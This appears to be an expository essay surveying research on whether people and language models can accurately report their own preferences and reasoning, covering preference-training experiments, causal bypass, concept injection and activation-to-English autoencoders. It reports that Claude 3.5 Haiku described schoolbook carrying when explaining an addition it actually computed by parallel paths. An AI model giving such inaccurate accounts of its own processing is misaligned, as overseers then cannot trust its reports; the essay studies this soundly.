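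The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished between reporting what one paid attention to during a task and explaining why one did something, which requires further inference. Someone adding two numbers in her head can usually report the digit she is carrying, but she may have to guess why she started with the left-hand column. Asking for explanations can also change how people perform the task. Šekrst and Geld describe Fox and colleagues' 2011 review of 94 studies, in which thinking aloud alone had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but having to describe or explain one's thinking was associated with changes in performance.

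People are much more accurate about how much each feature of an option mattered to them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size or a film's plot, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported ones. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the home studies.

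Participants might have inferred the weights by remembering what they had chosen. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for accurate estimates of the weights. The participants' own estimates correlated more strongly with the weights, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants probably had some information that the observers lacked.

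People in this experiment reported what mattered to them more accurately than the method they used to choose, such as considering only the most important attribute. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. They knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which may have made them more accurate than people usually are.

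### Training a model to have new preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, in four steps:

1. They gave each of 100 characters a kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. Each kind of choice involved five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight from −100 to 100 for each one.
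2. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training data.
3. They asked the trained models to make new choices for each character, each in a separate conversation, and estimated from these choices what weights the models were using.
4. In further separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only the weights.

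Each character takes the option with the higher total

U(x) = Σ w(i) · x(i)

where w(i) is the weight of attribute i and x(i) is the option's value on that attribute, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of −60 and ceiling height a weight of 100, and the flats are otherwise the same. A large flat with low ceilings, with values of 0.9 and 0.2, scores −54 + 20 = −34. A small flat with higher ceilings, with values of 0.3 and 0.5, scores −18 + 50 = 32, so Macbeth takes the small flat.

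The models learned these preferences well. The weights estimated from their choices correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The table shows how closely the weights the models reported matched those estimated from their choices.

| Whose reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model trained on the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
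| The same model, after seeing correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model trained on choices, reporting on new characters | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same model, after seeing correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A model can't use common sense to work out that Macbeth dislikes space, because his preferences were drawn at random and he was as likely to prefer small flats as large ones. But training might leave some of a model's ordinary preferences in place, and the model could guess those. The first row tests this with the original models, which had the same common sense, and their reports hardly matched the trained models' weights. The trained models also couldn't infer the weights from their choices, because they made those choices in other conversations.

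The last two rows are weaker evidence because the researchers hadn't trained the models on these characters' choices. When a model chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean, common sense can guide both the choice and the report. Some of the improvement from seeing correct reports could also come from the model learning how to use the scale. For example, a model might give price a weight of 80 because price matters a lot, when a preference for low prices should count as −80.

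### The stored-fact objection

A model may report the correct weights without reporting what drives its choices. Plunkett and colleagues accept that training the models on Macbeth's choices may also have disposed them to report his weights. Training could make a model choose high ceilings for Macbeth and separately store the fact that he likes them. Deleting the preference that drives the choices would then leave the report unchanged. Alternatively, a single stored preference could drive both the choices and the report. The reports would be equally accurate in either case.

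*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes this as a form of causal bypass, in which a change meant to alter an internal state also alters the report by another route. The paper compares this to a person who correctly says she used a mental shortcut, but only because she has read that people generally use them.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models, where they could look for a shared cause. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes. All five learned the choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. In a further run with that model, the ability to report developed late. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25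 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore learn to choose as Macbeth does without yet being able to report his preferences.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report its preferences accurately only if they are in a layer early enough for the network's existing ability to put things into words to use them. When they removed the effects of training layer by layer, the later version of the model responded five or six layers earlier than the early version. They then took a smaller model that had failed to report accurately and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became markedly more accurate.

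They also compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the choices of the same new character, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each of the newly trained parts contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. When the researchers kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other, the accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

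These results make two entirely separate stores less likely, at least for the accurate models as a group. Individual scores overlap, though, and some of the accurate models had low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator". All the accurate models were also built on the later version of the large model, so longer training may account for some of the difference.

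Even if the model's reports and choices share a cause, that doesn't mean that the model observes itself choosing. In the conversation where it reports the weights, it never states a choice, and it has no record of its choices in other conversations. At best it has access to a standing preference, which couldn't explain the time it chose the other flat because of an unlucky draw.

Tang and colleagues tried to remove causal bypass by overwriting internal values during training, so that the correct report depended on the new value. This also made reports more accurate for values that hadn't been overwritten. The reporting ability carried over to new positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers that the training hadn't covered.

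### Stated motivation and task choice

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) examines preferences that come from the models' ordinary training. The researchers asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, each model chose one of two tasks and carried it out. When a model chose the same task in two attempts, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other. When it switched, the ratings didn't differ significantly.

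The ratings therefore help predict what the models will choose, but an outsider might predict much of it too. The models gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining code and low ones to tasks such as counting to a billion, and the type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings. To test whether a model's ratings reflect anything specific to that model, researchers could compare them with its ratings for AI agents in general, as Blandfort and Pawar did with other behaviour.

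Nahum and colleagues also added sentences to the prompts. Promising a $1,000 reward for a task raised its rating and made the models more likely to choose it, while calling the effort pointless had the opposite effects. Ratings and choices therefore respond to the same wording, but this doesn't show that a state of being motivated causes both, since models could have learned separately how people talk about rewards and how people respond to them.

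### How a model describes its own arithmetic

A model that reports its preferences accurately may still be wrong about how it computes. Anthropic's 2025 circuit study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gives an example. It traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's correct answer to 36 + 59 to two parallel paths through the network. One path estimated the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95.

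When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9, which is the method taught in schools. That method does give 95, so nobody could tell from the arithmetic that the explanation was false.

The likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training strengthened whatever circuits produced correct sums, while the explanations came from text in which people describe carrying the one. Lindsey also cites mistaken descriptions of calculations as an example of inaccurate self-reports.

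The explanation would be more accurate if the model had written out the carrying before it answered, because it would then be describing steps in the text, which it could reread. The network might still compute each digit in some other way.

### Claiming and disowning a word

An agent that says "I meant to go left" is claiming that the choice was its own. Researchers can test such claims by prefilling, which means writing the start of a model's reply for it. In one experiment, Lindsey prefilled the word "bread", and Claude Opus 4.1 usually said it had not intended the word. It said this less often after Lindsey added a vector representing "bread" to the model's activations from before the prefilled word.

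The conversation contained the same text in both conditions, so the model can't have decided only by checking whether "bread" fitted the text. Lindsey concludes that it uses its earlier activations to judge whether it was responsible for the word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Injections had the most influence at an earlier layer for this ability than for two other introspective abilities Lindsey tested, which suggests that these models don't have one general mechanism for introspection.

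However, the model may be judging whether "bread" was a likely reply, rather than consulting anything like an intention. Injecting "bread" might make the earlier sentence seem to be partly about bread, so the word would look like a natural reply. A model that only estimated how likely the word was, given its earlier activations, would also deny intending "bread" without the injection and say it intended the word with the injection. Its answer would depend on an earlier state, but that state needn't be a plan to say the word.

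People in choice blindness experiments usually accept the swapped face as their own choice, while Claude usually disowns the prefilled word. But the swapped face was one of two the participant had been considering, whereas "bread" was unrelated to the sentence. A fairer comparison would prefill a word the model had nearly chosen. If models resemble the people in Rebouillat and colleagues' experiment, they should accept the substitute more often when they only weakly preferred the original, so an agent with a 51% chance of going left might readily explain why it had gone right.

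### Whether models notice changes to their activations

A model that can't tell when its processing has changed is unlikely to have detailed access to what made it choose. Lindsey tested whether models notice such changes by telling them that someone might inject a thought into their activations and asking whether they noticed one. When the injected vector was derived from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed an injected thought and related it to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength.

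Morris and Plunkett at first thought that this test avoided causal bypass, because a vector for capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of being injected. A commenter on their post compared the model to a playwright who has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" into a scene about brain stimulation. When the surgeon asks the patient if she feels anything, the playwright has her say "yes" so that she can mention an aardvark. An injected concept might likewise make a model more likely to answer "yes", since that answer allows it to name the concept next. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that the model could name a concept after either answer, and got similar results.

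Singh and colleagues raise a different problem with Lindsey's test. The model's state was unusual on exactly the trials where someone had injected a concept into its activations, so a model could answer correctly just by detecting that something was odd. They added trials that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its activations. Four open models often reported an injection on these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models, because outsiders can't alter their activations.

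They also re-examined a test that is closer to explaining a choice. The prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model then has to sort the learned fact, or the false claim, into one of three categories by how strongly it figures in the model's processing. Gemma-3-27B placed the learned fact correctly 48% of the time. A simple classifier that received only the words "France" and "Rome", and none of the model's later processing, scored 57%. So the model could have scored 48% without access to which claim had more influence on its processing.

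In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered one component of a model's computation and asked the model whether anything had changed. The same question was asked on sham runs, where nothing had changed, so a model could not score well by always answering "yes". Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUC for telling altered runs from sham runs was 0.5007, no better than guessing.

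The activations contained the information, since a probe could tell altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes got all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs right, so the test can detect the ability when a model has it. As in Rubin and colleagues' experiment, the untrained models seem to have the information but fail to put it into words.

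Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but reported less confidence when its computation had changed. Its confidence distinguished changed from unchanged runs with an AUC of 0.647. This might be weak evidence that the model has some access to its own computation, or the change might have disrupted the network enough to lower its confidence in any answer.

These results don't contradict Lindsey's, because Ferrara's models are small and the two tests alter models in different ways.

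### Translating activations into English

Instead of asking a model for its reasons, researchers can train a copy of it to describe its activations. A natural language autoencoder, which Šekrst and Geld criticise, has two parts. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h and writes a short description of it in English. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the verbaliser when the recovered vector ĥ is close to the original. The usual score is

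FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a state without correctly explaining what it does. Suppose the verbaliser outputs, "The storeroom behind the right-hand door, which the agent is considering and about to reject." The reconstructor may need only the words about the storeroom, in which case the score would be just as high if the rest, which is the part about the agent's choice, were missing or false.

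Changing an internal state can test whether it contributed to a model's answer. In Anthropic's circuit study, Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature for Texas was active as it worked out the answer. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This kind of change is expected if the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and it would not have happened if the Texas feature had played no part. A high reconstruction score alone gives no basis for predicting such a change.

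The developers of these autoencoders checked some descriptions in other ways. In one case, a model ignored the output of a rigged tool and repeated its earlier answer. According to the descriptions, it was using a cached answer, and a separate analysis of the network confirmed this. In another case, the researchers changed the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed a vector from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

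Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments connect the descriptions to behaviour, but they think a successful edit doesn't show whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards some output. When the developers removed individual claims from descriptions, removing true claims affected the reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims close to the subject affected it more than removing unrelated ones. All of those claims were about the text the model had read, not what the model was doing with it. The developers therefore recommend using the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means.
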